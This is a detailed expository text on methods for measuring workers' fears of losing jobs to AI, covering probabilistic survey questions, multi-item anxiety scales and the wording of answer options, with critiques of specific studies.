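A German household panel made it possible to test whether numerical answers also predict job loss better than verbal ones. Its interviewers regularly asked workers how likely they were to lose their job in the next two years. Until 1998 the answers were "definitely", "probably", "probably not" and "definitely not", and from 1999 they ran from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Dickerson and Green (2009), in *Fears and realisations of employment insecurity*, compared the answers of 6,696 people who had used both scales and found that the numerical answers predicted actual job losses better. However, the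 two sets of answers came from different years, and the comparison left out people who were out of work by 1999, including some who had correctly expected to lose their jobs.

Delavande and Manski, in *Probabilistic Polling and Voting in the 2008 Presidential Election*, found a similar advantage in election polling. The percentage chances Americans gave of voting and of choosing each candidate helped predict what they did, even after accounting for their verbal answers.

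### Zeros, fifties and a misleading average

Few people use the whole scale. According to *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, answers that aren't multiples of 5 are rare, and most of those are close to 0 or 100. When Dominitz and Manski asked about job loss, burglary and health insurance, almost a third of the answers were 0.

A 0 does not always mean that the worker sees no risk. In the German panel, 42% of workers answered 0 on the numerical scale, but only 33% had chosen "definitely not" on the verbal one, so some who would have said "probably not" seem to have rounded down. Within two years, 5.9% of those who answered 0 had lost their job.

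An answer of 50 is harder to interpret. It may be a real estimate, or it may mean "I have no idea", like the "not sure" in Stack Overflow's survey of developers. Dominitz and Manski found that 11% of respondents answered 50 to the question about burglary, compared with 19% of those who had also answered 50 about health insurance. Some people may therefore use 50 for any question they find difficult. Even a few such answers can change the mean. If 90 of 100 workers give answers averaging 10% and the other ten say 50 because they have no idea, the mean rises from 10% to 14%.

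High answers pull the mean well above the median. In Dominitz and Manski's survey, the mean chance of job loss was 18% and the median was 5%. The 18% also overstates the risk seen by people in work, because Dominitz and Manski counted 88 unemployed respondents as 100% certain to lose a job. The mean is about 15% without them and without the 135 people temporarily away from work, whom Dominitz and Manski counted as 5%. *Worker Perceptions of Job Insecurity in the Mid-1990s*, which covers 3,600 respondents to the same survey up to early 1998, also reports that most workers saw little or no risk and some saw a moderate to high one.

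Workers in Germany and Australia also overestimated their risk. From 1999 to 2005, German workers put their chance of losing their job within two years at 21.4% on average, and 9.7% lost theirs. Australians put their chance within one year at 10.1% on average, and 4.9% lost theirs. Dickerson and Green still found the answers informative, because people who gave higher numbers lost their jobs more often. Among Germans who said they were 100% certain to lose their job, 42% did.

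Some workers give inconsistent percentages. The Australian survey asked for the chance of being dismissed and the chance of leaving voluntarily, and in 5.3% of cases the two added up to more than 100%, although a person can't leave the same job both ways.

### The Hartley survey

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed 25,146 people in the United States in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026. They asked for the probability that within two years "you will lose your job due to generative AI", giving ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples of generative AI. The mean answer was 20% overall, 25% among people who used generative AI at work and 18% among those who did not.

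Hartley and colleagues left the question out of the first wave, and in the next four they asked only people who used AI at work. They first asked everyone in March 2026, so the 18% for non-users comes from a single wave. The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* found that the share of workers concerned about losing their job to AI grew during 2025 at all education levels and ages. If the 25% for users pools answers from 2025 and 2026, their average in March 2026 alone was therefore probably higher, and the gap between the groups wider.

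Hartley and colleagues describe the 20% as the belief of the average American worker, but the March 2026 questionnaire put the question only to people who had heard of generative AI. If one worker in ten had not heard of it and would have answered 0, the mean for all workers would be 18%. Hartley and colleagues weighted the answers by age, race and education, but the respondents were volunteers from a panel run by the survey company Dynata.

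The mean is also a poor guide to what a typical worker believes. Among people who did not use AI at work, the mean answer was 18%, but 53% put their chance of losing their job below 5%. The other 47% must therefore have given answers averaging between about 33% and 38%. So most non-users see almost no danger, a large minority see a serious one, and few hold a belief close to 18%.

Users were less sure that they were safe: 40% put their chance of losing their job below 5%, and 10% put it above 50%. The answers above 50% account for between 5 and 10 points of the users' mean of 25%.

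### Which users are most afraid

Among people who used AI at work, each extra ten hours of use a week went with a 3.2-point higher reported chance of losing their job, comparing people in the same broad occupational group and adjusting for gender, race, age and education. The median user spent five hours a week with AI, which corresponds to a modest 1.6 points. Most of the seven-point gap between users and non-users must therefore have other sources, such as their occupations. Like Gallup's finding that frequent users are more afraid, this one doesn't show whether use causes fear.

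Hartley and colleagues also split users at the median level of fear and compared the tasks each half used AI for.

| Task | More fearful half | Less fearful half |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Equipment maintenance | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Critical thinking | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |

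Their explanation is that people who use AI to draft text see it as help with their own work, while people who watch it write code or design a system see it doing the central part of their job. This is plausible for some workers, but the more fearful half still used AI for writing twice as often as for programming, and it is hard to see why a chatbot's help with equipment maintenance would be so alarming. The two halves may contain people in different jobs, whose levels of fear would differ whatever they used AI for.

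Hartley and colleagues list averages for the occupations that most often use AI for a given task, and these averages support this second reading. They are also among the few figures on individual professions from a general survey of workers.

| Occupation | Mean chance of losing the job to AI, users only | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing agents | 38.4% | 14 |
| Research scientists | 37.1% | 25 |
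| Software and web developers | 26.4% | 228 |
| Data scientists | 14.0% | 15 |
| Lawyers and judicial law clerks | 10.9% | 69 |
| University teachers of health subjects | 4.1% | 17 |

Marketing agents, lawyers and university teachers of health subjects are all among the occupations that use AI most for writing, but their average estimates of the chance of job loss range from 4% to 38%. Lawyers may feel safer than marketing agents because only a qualified lawyer can sign a filing or appear in court, while a marketing agent's clients can freely use a chatbot instead. Software developers, the heaviest users of AI for programming, were only slightly more afraid than AI users in general, at 26% compared with 25%.

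Most of these groups are too small to rank reliably. If the standard deviation of the answers within an occupation were 25 points, the margin of error would be about ±3 points for 228 developers, ±6 for 69 lawyers and ±13 for a group of 15. The difference between developers and lawyers is therefore probably real, but the difference between data scientists and lawyers could easily be due to chance.

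### Is 20% more than the risk from everything else?

Hartley and colleagues conclude that the 20% slightly exceeds the rate at which American workers lose their jobs over two years from all causes combined. If so, workers would fear AI alone more than the facts justify fearing everything together. But the rate they cite from a government survey, 16%, covers one year. If a worker has a 16% risk in each of two years, the chance of losing a job at least once is

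$$1 - (1 - 0.16)^2 \approx 0.29$$

The 20% is well below this 29%, and so does not exceed the two-year rate.

The calculation assumes that losing a job in the first year doesn't change the risk of losing one in the second. In practice some people lose jobs repeatedly, which lowers the share who lose at least one. But the two-year rate would fall below 20% only if more than three-quarters of the people who lost a job in the first year lost another in the second. In Dickerson and Green's Australian figures, 4.9% of workers lost a job in the first year and another 1.9% in the second. With the same pattern in the United States, 16% in one year would become about 22% in two, still above 20%.

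A better comparison is with workers' estimates of their risk of job loss from all causes. For 2024, Hartley and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey with a mean estimate of 13% over 12 months, which compounds to 24% over two years. In August 2026, the New York Fed reported a mean of 13.8%, or about 26% over two years. Taken at face value, the answers mean that workers attribute roughly four-fifths of their total risk of job loss to generative AI.

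This is hard to believe, because the total has not risen. Dominitz and Manski's respondents gave a mean chance of job loss of about 15% for the next 12 months in the mid-1990s, when no worker could have been thinking of chatbots. If American workers had added a large new danger to the old ones, the New York Fed's figure should be well above that. The surveys used different samples and methods, so the comparison is rough. More likely, people give a higher number when a question names a vivid cause than when they must think of the causes themselves. People who answer 50 because they have no idea would inflate both figures, but they would inflate the AI figure more if more people are unsure about AI.

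Researchers could check how far to trust these percentages by asking the same workers, in random order, for their chance of losing their job to AI and their chance of losing it for any reason. The more workers who give a higher figure for AI, the less the percentages can be trusted, because the chance of losing a job to AI can't exceed the chance of losing it for any reason.

### What has happened to jobs so far

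Hartley and colleagues tested whether job losses were greater in occupations more exposed to AI, using the same exposure estimates by Eloundou and others that Makridis used. They compared more and less exposed occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If AI was displacing workers, job advertisements should have fallen and moves into unemployment should have risen in the more exposed occupations, relative to the others. The method assumes that without ChatGPT all the occupations would have followed the same trend.

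Hartley and colleagues used each occupation's exposure to AI to predict the share of its workers who use it. For each ten percentage points of predicted use, job advertisements fell by 2.7%, and the monthly rate at which workers moved into unemployment rose by 0.14 points. Neither change was statistically significant, including when they left out more or fewer of the small occupations and when they compared only the most and least exposed quarters.

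They argue that these results rule out anything close to large-scale displacement. The 95% range for advertisements excludes a fall of more than about 8%, but the range for unemployment includes a rise of up to 0.37 percentage points a month, about a third of the usual rate of around 1.1%. If a rise of that size lasted two years, it would add roughly eight or nine moves into unemployment for every 100 workers. The data show no sign that this happened, but they aren't precise enough to rule it out.

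Hartley and colleagues did find a significant effect when they replaced their exposure estimates with a score from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Each ten points of predicted use went with an 11% fall in job advertisements. They discount this result because Anthropic built its score largely from observed use of AI. Firms already under pressure to cut costs may advertise fewer jobs and also push their staff to use AI, so AI use may not have caused the fall. That is a fair objection, but a score based on actual use may also be better at identifying the jobs that AI has changed. Even with Anthropic's score, they found no significant rise in moves into unemployment.

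The advertisements they studied run to February 2025, and the unemployment records to November 2025. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, likewise found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or recorded hours in Denmark, even though most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots. Because they linked surveys of AI use to official employment records, their result doesn't depend on workers' judgement of why their jobs changed.

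A more recent survey relied on that judgement. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned the polling company YouGov to question 1,250 employed Americans between 30 July and 4 August 2026. As he reported in Fortune, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 95% said they had not. More reported gains from AI, with 9% reporting a promotion linked to it and 6% a job that had not existed before.

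YouGov surveyed no unemployed people, and the official unemployment rate was 4.1% at the time. Even if every unemployed American had lost their last job to AI, the share of the labour force that had lost a job to AI would be only about 7%, not counting people who had given up looking for work. Workers may also be wrong about why they lost a job. A copywriter dismissed in a "restructuring" may never learn that her employer bought a chatbot subscription the same month, and another employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

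### Jobs that nobody lost

A young graduate can be worse off because of AI without losing a job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread displacement. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

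The 19% is the fall in young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones, not the share of young workers who were dismissed. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones, and 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to less hiring, not to more people leaving their jobs. A 25-year-old programmer leaves the age group on her next birthday, so if her employer hires fewer 22-year-olds, the group shrinks without any dismissals.

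Hartley's question asks workers about the job they have, so it can't detect AI's effect on hiring. The people most affected may be graduates who have never had a job and so aren't included in surveys of workers. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, and human resources executives said that AI's effects were clearer in merged roles and in hires that companies avoided making.

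It remains unclear whether AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and point out that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some trends began before generative AI was widely used, and that national surveys show smaller differences than their payroll records. But the gap grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

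### Why the forecast could still be right

This evidence doesn't show that the workers' 20% is wrong, mainly because the two years they were asked about are not over. Hartley and colleagues first asked AI users in early 2025, so the earliest answers cover the period to early 2027. The answers from all workers date from March 2026 and cover the period to March 2028. The job advertisement data in their test end before most of these periods begin, so the test shows that workers' fears had not already come true, but not whether they will.

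At an even pace, however, the workers' forecast of 20% over 24 months means that more than 3% would lose their jobs to AI between the March survey and the end of July. YouGov found about the same share over three and a half years. Unless the jobless people missing from YouGov's figure would raise it a great deal, losses would have to speed up sharply for the forecast to be right.

Workers' fears of losing their jobs may still prove justified. Employers take time to reorganise, and Dixon points out that newer AI systems that act on their own can automate more of a job than earlier chatbots could. Workers may also notice the danger before it appears in any statistics. A paralegal, for example, may see a chatbot draft her contracts before her firm decides how to respond. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether workers are foreseeing real losses or misreading their experience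 of a tool that will change jobs more than it eliminates them.

The German record suggests that workers' estimates are informative but too high, since workers there were right about who was at greater risk but expected about twice as many losses as occurred. If Americans overestimate the danger from AI by the same factor, about 9% of workers would lose their jobs to it within two years. That is less than half of what they expect, but three times the share that YouGov found for the whole period since 2023. The same factor may not apply to AI, because German workers were judging familiar risks such as recessions and plant closures.

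To find out whether workers who answered 50% meant it as an estimate, Hartley and colleagues would have to contact the same people again in March 2028, as the German interviewers did. They would need to ask about job losses from any cause as well as from AI, because many people won't know why they were dismissed. If those who had answered 50% had lost their jobs no more often than those who had answered 10%, then 50% was mostly a way of saying "I don't know".

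## Scales built from several questions

A single question, whether answered in words or in percentages, measures each worker only once. A worker may misread it, or answer more gloomily than usual because a colleague resigned that morning. Such errors matter little in a large poll, but a psychologist who wants to know whether the workers who feel most threatened are also the ones planning to leave needs a dependable figure for each person. Psychologists therefore ask everyone several similar questions and average each person's answers, so that the errors cancel out. They call the set of questions a scale, a word they also use for the answer options of a single question, such as the five-point ratings in the health surveys.

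### How consistent the answers are

Averaging helps only if the items measure roughly the same thing. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability that normally lies between 0 and 1. Suppose four workers rate three statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The bottom row gives each column's variance, a measure of how widely the answers spread around their average.

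| Worker | "AI could replace me" | "I worry about my job" | "I worry about my industry" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuary | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Teacher | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Paralegal | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Translator | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 18.5 |

For a scale of *k* items, with item variances σᵢ² and a variance of the totals σ_T², the formula is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right) = \frac{3}{2}\left(1 - \frac{7}{18.5}\right) \approx 0.93$$

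The totals vary far more than the separate items because workers who rate one statement high tend to rate the others high too. If the answers were unrelated, the variance of the totals would be about 7 and alpha would be about 0. Researchers commonly accept an alpha of 0.7 or more.

Alpha also rises with the number of items. If every pair of items correlates at 0.5 (0 means no relationship, 1 means a perfect one), three items give an alpha of 0.75 and 21 items give 0.95. Asking nearly the same question four times also raises it. A high alpha shows that people answered consistently, but their answers may reflect general pessimism rather than fear of losing their jobs.

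### Brougham and Haar's four statements

In *STARA* (smart technology, AI, robotics and algorithms), Brougham and Haar (2018) developed a short scale that many later researchers have used. Respondents first read that these technologies "are expected to change some workplaces and jobs within the next 10 years", then rated four statements with their current job in mind, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

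| Statement, shortened | Loading |
|---|---|
| My job could be replaced | 0.700 |
| I worry that technology will be able to do what I do now | 0.876 |
| I worry about my future in my organisation | 0.922 |
| I worry about my future in my industry | 0.875 |

The loadings come from factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items that the same people tend to rate high or low. The analyst assumes that each group reflects one underlying attitude, called a factor, and an item's loading is its correlation with that factor. Brougham and Haar found a single factor behind all four items. Squaring a loading gives the share of the item's variation that the factor accounts for, which is 49% for the statement about replacement and between 77% and 85% for the three about worry. The score therefore mostly measures worry and, to a lesser extent, the expectation of job loss.

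Mixing these questions in one scale can give people with different views the same score. An engineer near retirement who is certain that software will replace him, but doesn't mind, might answer 5, 1, 1, 1, for an average of 2.0. A manager who feels safe but fears for her industry might answer 1, 1, 1, 5 and get the same average.

Brougham and Haar tested the scale on 120 service workers in New Zealand, about a third of them university graduates, and got an alpha of 0.85. They call what it measures "awareness", which is misleading because a lawyer who has studied the technology closely and concluded that her job is safe would get the lowest possible score. *How do employees feel about the 4th industrial revolution*, Haar's slides on a later survey of 505 New Zealand employees, calls the same measure job insecurity. That survey asked about awareness separately, and only 13% of the employees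 had actively researched how technology might affect their job.

### The AI Anxiety Scale and its many versions

Wang and Wang introduced a longer scale in *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence anxiety scale* (2022) and tested it on 301 people. It has 21 statements, each answered on a seven-point scale. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a study of music students, lists the scale's four parts: eight statements on learning to use AI, six on job replacement, four on the risks AI poses to society and three on human-like AI.

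*AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers* reports that the job-replacement part had an alpha of 0.917 in the original study. One item in that part reads "I am afraid that AI techniques/products will replace someone's job". A tenured professor could strongly agree out of concern for her students. A high score may therefore show fear for other people's work, which polls find to be much more common than fear for one's own.

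The total is even less informative about jobs, because only six of the 21 items concern them. Its alpha of 0.964 is higher than Brougham and Haar's 0.85 mostly because the scale is longer. The two figures imply nearly the same average correlation between items, about 0.56 for the long scale and 0.59 for the short one.

Researchers often change the scale before using it:

- *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*, a study of nursing students, gave it with five answer points, so totals run from 21 to 105 and not from 21 to 147.
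- *Attitudes towards AI counseling* labelled the answers from "not at all" to "completely", which measures strength of feeling where other versions measure agreement.
- *The Relationship Between Career Adaptability and Work Engagement Among Young Chinese Workers* kept only five items, drawn from the parts on learning and job replacement. A worker who dreads training courses but feels secure could score as high as one who fears dismissal.
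- *Is employment anxiety among vocal music students associated with AI replacement concerns?* used 14 items, chosen to shorten the questionnaire and without a formal validation of the shorter form.

*Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* (Kahraman, Yüceler Kaçmaz and Akutay, 2026) pooled five studies that used either the 21-item version of the scale or a 16-item one, and reported a mean total of 59.26, which it called moderate. Family doctors in one study averaged 76.30 on the long version, and nurse academics in another averaged 57.59 on the short one. Both groups averaged about 3.6 per item, so the gap between their totals comes almost entirely from the different lengths of the scales. The pooled mean therefore combines totals that aren't comparable. The paper also estimates that about 99% of the variation between the studies was due to something other than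 chance, so the average describes none of them well.

The nurses' pooled score for job replacement, 12.40, is also hard to interpret. It would average about 2.1 per item on a version with six items and seven answer points, which is low, but 3.1 on a version with four items and five points, which is slightly above the midpoint. Without knowing which version the nurses answered, a reader can't tell whether they were afraid of losing their jobs.

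### Techno-insecurity

Another group of scales measures fear of job loss as one part of technostress, the strain of using technology and adapting to it. The most common framework, from 2008, has five parts. One is techno-insecurity, the fear of losing a job because of technology. The other four cover working faster and longer, intrusion into private life, difficulty learning the tools, and constant change.

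In *Technostress in the Age of AI*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) reworded these items to refer to AI and software development, and had software professionals answer them on a five-point scale. Their techno-insecurity items cover concerns about both employment and professional relevance. A developer who expects to keep her job but spend her time checking a chatbot's code may agree with the items on relevance and disagree with those on employment.

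The scale scores have not yet been analysed, only the written answers of the first 121 respondents, in 26 countries. In those answers, 55 respondents (45%) described insecurity about whether software careers would remain viable, while 29 saw AI as an opportunity. The 45% is not the share who fear losing their jobs. The question asked how, "if at all", AI had created "concerns, uncertainty, or pressure" about their future careers, wording that leads people to think of a concern. Some wrote about declining demand for developers and about finding the next job, which a survey statement about the current job would miss.

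*Technostress and generative AI in the workplace* (Högemann, Hein and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite in interviews with 15 young professionals in IT, research, finance and marketing. Thirteen rejected the idea that generative AI threatened their jobs, and two were neutral. Four or five people reported each of the other four kinds of technostress. A single technostress score would have combined these answers, so an overworked marketing manager who didn't fear dismissal could have scored as high as one who did. With only 15 people, recruited through professional networks, the study can't show how common either kind of worker is.

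### Statements with a "not" in them

Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues (2025) developed AGAWA, a scale of attitudes to generative AI as a colleague, in *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*. They asked 296 students in Poland to rate eight draft statements on a seven-point scale. They worded the statements about threat as denials so that agreement always meant a favourable attitude. One statement was that the development of generative AI "does not pose a threat to my future job", and another was that the respondent was "not worried" that it might soon replace knowledge workers entirely.

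A student who fears for her future job must therefore disagree that there is no threat. People reading quickly may miss the "not" or lose track of which answer expresses their view, so the analyst records the opposite of what they meant. Suppose the third statement in the earlier example had been "I do not worry about my industry", and the analyst reversed the answers afterwards (5 becomes 1, 4 becomes 2, and so on). The translator, who is very worried, overlooks the "not" and answers 5, which the analyst turns into 1. Her total falls from 15 to 11, the same as the paralegal's, and the scale's alpha falls from 0.93 to 0.55.

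Such mistakes pull the result towards the middle, even in a large sample, because each one moves a person to the opposite side. In Haar's survey, 16% of employees agreed that technology could replace their job and 67% disagreed. If one person in ten had misread a negated version of that statement, about 21% would have appeared to agree. In a workforce where most people were afraid, the same mistakes would make fear look less common.

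Researchers still have a reason to include statements worded in opposite directions, because anyone who ticks "agree" for all of them gives contradictory answers and can be spotted. They can reverse a statement without negating it. For example, "My job is safe from AI" reverses "AI threatens my job" without a "not" that respondents could overlook.

Sikorski and colleagues dropped both of their statements about jobs. Factor analysis grouped these with a third, that AI will not surpass human intellectual abilities in the respondent's lifetime, but the alpha for the three was below 0.5, which means their average correlation was below about 0.25. The negatives may have confused the students, but the statements also cover different things, since a trainee psychologist can feel sure of her own future and still worry about translators. A fourth negated statement, about having no moral objection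 to using AI at work, fitted well with the positively worded ones, so negation alone doesn't make an item fit badly. Sikorski and colleagues could have measured the effect of negation by giving a random half of the students the negated versions and the other half the plain ones.

The published AGAWA scale has four statements, which say that companies using generative AI will gain an advantage, that they should use it as much as legally possible, that it will support the respondent's work, and that using it raises no moral objection. Its reliability is respectable (alpha = 0.804), but it no longer includes a statement about job loss. A student who expects AI to help her for a few years and then end her career could get the top score. Grassini's *Development and validation of the AI Attitude Scale (AIAS-4)* likewise started with five items, one reverse-scored, and ended with four. That scale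 has the same initials as the AI Anxiety Scale, so readers need to check which one an article used, because a high score on Grassini's means a favourable attitude.

### Four kinds of threat and the use of AI

In *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) measured four kinds of perceived threat separately instead of using one overall score. They surveyed 2,257 employees of one organisation on a five-point scale and examined how each kind of threat related to whether people used AI, how often, and for how long they had done so. The means below are averages of their figures for analysts, consultants, managers and directors, weighted by group size.

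| Kind of threat | What a high score means | Mean | Link with AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in work | AI adds tasks and responsibilities | 3.2 | Longer and slightly more frequent use |
| Loss of control | Less say over how to do the work | 2.3 | Slightly more likely to use AI at all |
| Loss of skills | Own knowledge loses value | 2.7 | None found |
| Loss of status | Lower standing in the organisation | 2.2 | Less use, but not statistically significant |

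Only the link between changes in work and length of use is well established. Reich and colleagues tested four threats against three measures of use. The links with frequency and with loss of control only just passed the usual threshold, and in 12 tests such a result can easily be luck. The whole model, which also included four features of people's jobs, explained 3% of the differences in how often employees used AI and 4% in how long they had used it. Having a job that required varied skills predicted whether someone used AI better than any of the threats did.

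The direction of the well-established link is also unclear. As Reich and colleagues acknowledge, use may have produced the perception, because people who have used AI for two years have had more time to see it change their work.

Their results seem to conflict with Makridis's finding in the Gallup panel that frequent users were more likely to expect to lose their jobs, but none of the four threats is job loss. Loss of status comes closest, and an employee may expect to lose status but keep her job. Reich and colleagues also entered all four threats into one model, so each result shows only what that threat adds to the others. Any general unease that raised all four scores would be hard to see in these separate results.

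### Burnout and intention to leave

Brougham and Haar found that workers with higher scores were more likely to be thinking of leaving (a correlation of 0.29), more cynical about their work (0.33) and more depressed by it (0.25). These correlations mean that the score accounts for 6% to 11% of the differences between people in each outcome. With 120 respondents, the correlation with intention to leave could plausibly be from about 0.12 to 0.45. High scores went with thoughts of leaving mainly among younger workers, perhaps because older ones expected to retire before the technology arrived.

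Haar's survey of 505 employees also linked higher scores to thoughts of leaving, and to burnout, anxiety and depression.

In both surveys, people reported their fears and their mood in the same questionnaire, so general gloom may explain part of the link between the two. Brougham and Haar tested whether a single factor dominated all the answers, and the largest factor accounted for less than 30% of the variation. That rules out only an extreme case, since a moderate effect of mood could still produce correlations of 0.3.

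Most of the research on these scales is limited because it measured anxiety only once. Kahraman and colleagues reviewed nine studies, of which eight measured it once and eight came from Turkey. The one study that measured anxiety more than once tested 47 operating-room nurses before and after training on AI and robotic nursing, and their anxiety rose. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may not have caused the rise.

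Makridis compared the same workers over time, which gives stronger evidence on outcomes, but he relied on a single question about likelihood. A study could combine his design with a better measure by giving the same professionals a multi-item scale every few months and recording who later resigned or fell ill.

### What a mean of 3.2 leaves out

Reich and colleagues found a mean of 3.2 for changes in work, which is above the midpoint of 3 but does not show that most employees feel threatened. The three invented workforces below all have a mean of 3.2 on one five-point item.

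| Answer | Mostly neutral | Spread out | Polarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree (5) | 10% | 15% | 0% |
| Agree (4) | 0% | 30% | 73% |
| Neutral (3) | 90% | 25% | 0% |
| Disagree (2) | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Strongly disagree (1) | 0% | 10% | 27% |
| Share who agree | 10% | 45% | 73% |

These are the lowest and highest possible shares, and a more typical case falls between them. The standard deviation, about 0.83 for changes in work, narrows the range. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 60% of employees would score above 3, and about 17% would score 4 or more.

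Neither figure is the share of people who feel threatened, because that share again depends on the cut-off. On a four-item scale, an employee who is neutral on three statements and agrees with one scores 3.25, which is above the midpoint but hardly shows alarm. The content of the questions matters too, since the 3.2 concerns extra tasks and responsibilities, which a junior consultant hoping for promotion might welcome. The mean for loss of status was 2.2.

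Haar avoided most of this uncertainty by publishing the answers to each statement. The means in the table follow from his percentages.

| Statement, shortened | Agree or strongly agree | Disagree or strongly disagree | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| My job could be replaced | 16% | 67% | 2.2 |
| Worried about what I do now | 10% | 75% | 2.0 |
| Worried about the organisation | 14% | 72% | 2.1 |
| Worried about the industry | 17% | 71% | 2.2 |

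The mean for the whole scale was 2.1, close to "disagree", and Haar called it low. Yet about one employee in six agreed that technology could replace their job. In his data, 15% of employees scored above 3 on the four statements together, and 23% strongly disagreed with all of them. Those two percentages describe the workforce better than the mean does, and any researcher with the individual answers can calculate them.

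## How the wording of the answer options changes the results

Respondents can choose only from the answers a survey offers, so the options affect the result before anyone picks a cut-off or calculates a mean. This is easiest to see when the options are whole sentences. Two sentences about AI and jobs can differ in how bad the outcome is, when it comes, whose jobs it affects and how certain the respondent has to be, while "somewhat likely" and "very likely" differ only in degree.

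### Options written as whole sentences

Marketing AI Institute, which sells AI courses, polls its podcast listeners every week. Its *67% of Professionals See AI as a Near-Term or Immediate Job Threat* gives the results of a 2025 poll, answered by 115 people, on how they felt about AI's impact on job security.

| Option, shortened | Share |
|---|---|
| An immediate threat, already displacing workers | 28% |
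| A near-term threat, within one to two years | 39% |
| A long-term "rebalancing" with no net loss of jobs | 25% |
| More jobs and value created than disrupted | 8% |

The 67% in the headline is the sum of the first two rows, and both of those options specify a date that is close. A copywriter who expects AI to take her job in five years can't truthfully choose either. She may also expect an overall loss of jobs, which the other two options rule out. Those two are about the total number of jobs instead of a threat, so someone who thinks that AI is already displacing workers but will create more jobs in the end agrees with both the first option and the last. No option lets people answer that AI doesn't threaten their job, or that they don't know.

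The missing "no threat" option probably didn't raise the 67% much, because unworried listeners could choose one of the last two rows. Listeners who expect a threat in five or ten years are a likelier source of error, since "near-term threat" may be the closest option to what they think. The 67% could then be a fair count of listeners who see a threat at some point, but too high a count of those who see one in the next two years. The Institute could have avoided the problem by asking separately whether AI threatens the respondent's job and when.

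The "professionals" in the headline are also an unusual group, since they listen to a podcast about AI and 92% of them use AI tools at least several times a week. Even a random sample of 115 people would have a margin of error of nearly nine points.

In *Career anxiety in the age of artificial intelligence*, Islam, Piyas and colleagues (2026) used five sentences to ask 3,156 students at five universities in Bangladesh about the future of AI.

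| Opening | Rest of the sentence, shortened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "I strongly believe" | AI will completely take over human jobs and seriously threaten humanity | 15.4% |
| "I believe" | AI will replace many jobs and cause major problems | 16.1% |
| "I think" | AI will replace some jobs but also create opportunities | 43.0% |
| "I believe" | AI will mostly assist people and replace few jobs | 11.9% |
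| "I strongly believe" | AI can't take over what people do and will be helpful | 13.6% |

The most popular option is the hardest to interpret because it combines job losses with job gains. Students could choose it whether they expect AI to destroy ten jobs for every one it creates or the reverse. It is also the only option that starts with "I think", so students who are certain that the effects will be mixed have to accept tentative wording. The first option combines the loss of all jobs with a danger to humanity, but a student might believe only one of these.

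These answers could support several conclusions. About 31% of the students chose one of the two gloomiest sentences, 75% chose a sentence in which AI replaces at least some jobs, and 69% chose one that mentions new opportunities or help for people. Islam and colleagues concluded that most students see AI as a potential career threat and not as an opportunity. Their table supports the weaker claim that, among students who took a side, more were gloomy (31%) than hopeful (25%).

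None of the five sentences mentions the student's own career. Islam and colleagues asked about that separately, and 66% of the students reported moderate or high career anxiety because of AI. So at least 35% were moderately or highly anxious but chose neither of the gloomiest sentences. The researchers also asked when AI could take over human jobs completely, with answers from "1–5 years" to "never". Average anxiety was highest among students who chose the shortest period and lowest among those who chose "never".

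A third set of sentences comes from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment on descriptions that make AI seem human. Respondents could answer that AI may be a useful tool but human experts will still be needed, that AI will replace human experts and put them out of a job, or that they were unsure. The first two answers poorly describe the view of a solicitor who expects her firm to keep three of its ten paralegals. If she chooses "unsure", the researchers will count her with people who have no opinion, even though she has a specific forecast.

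### Results that differ side by side

The accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveyed 1,035 American white-collar workers in 2023. According to SiliconANGLE's *Just 42% of US workers see generative AI as a threat* (2023), 43% believed that generative AI posed an immediate threat to their jobs, but only 19% were concerned that it would make their role irrelevant. (The 42% in the headline looks like a slip. In the article, it is the share of workers who thought their company was good at teaching AI skills.)

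Since the same people answered both questions, at least 24% of them saw an immediate threat without fearing irrelevance. They may have been thinking of lower pay, or of losing out to a colleague who is quicker with the tools. Becoming irrelevant is also a more extreme outcome than having a threatened job.

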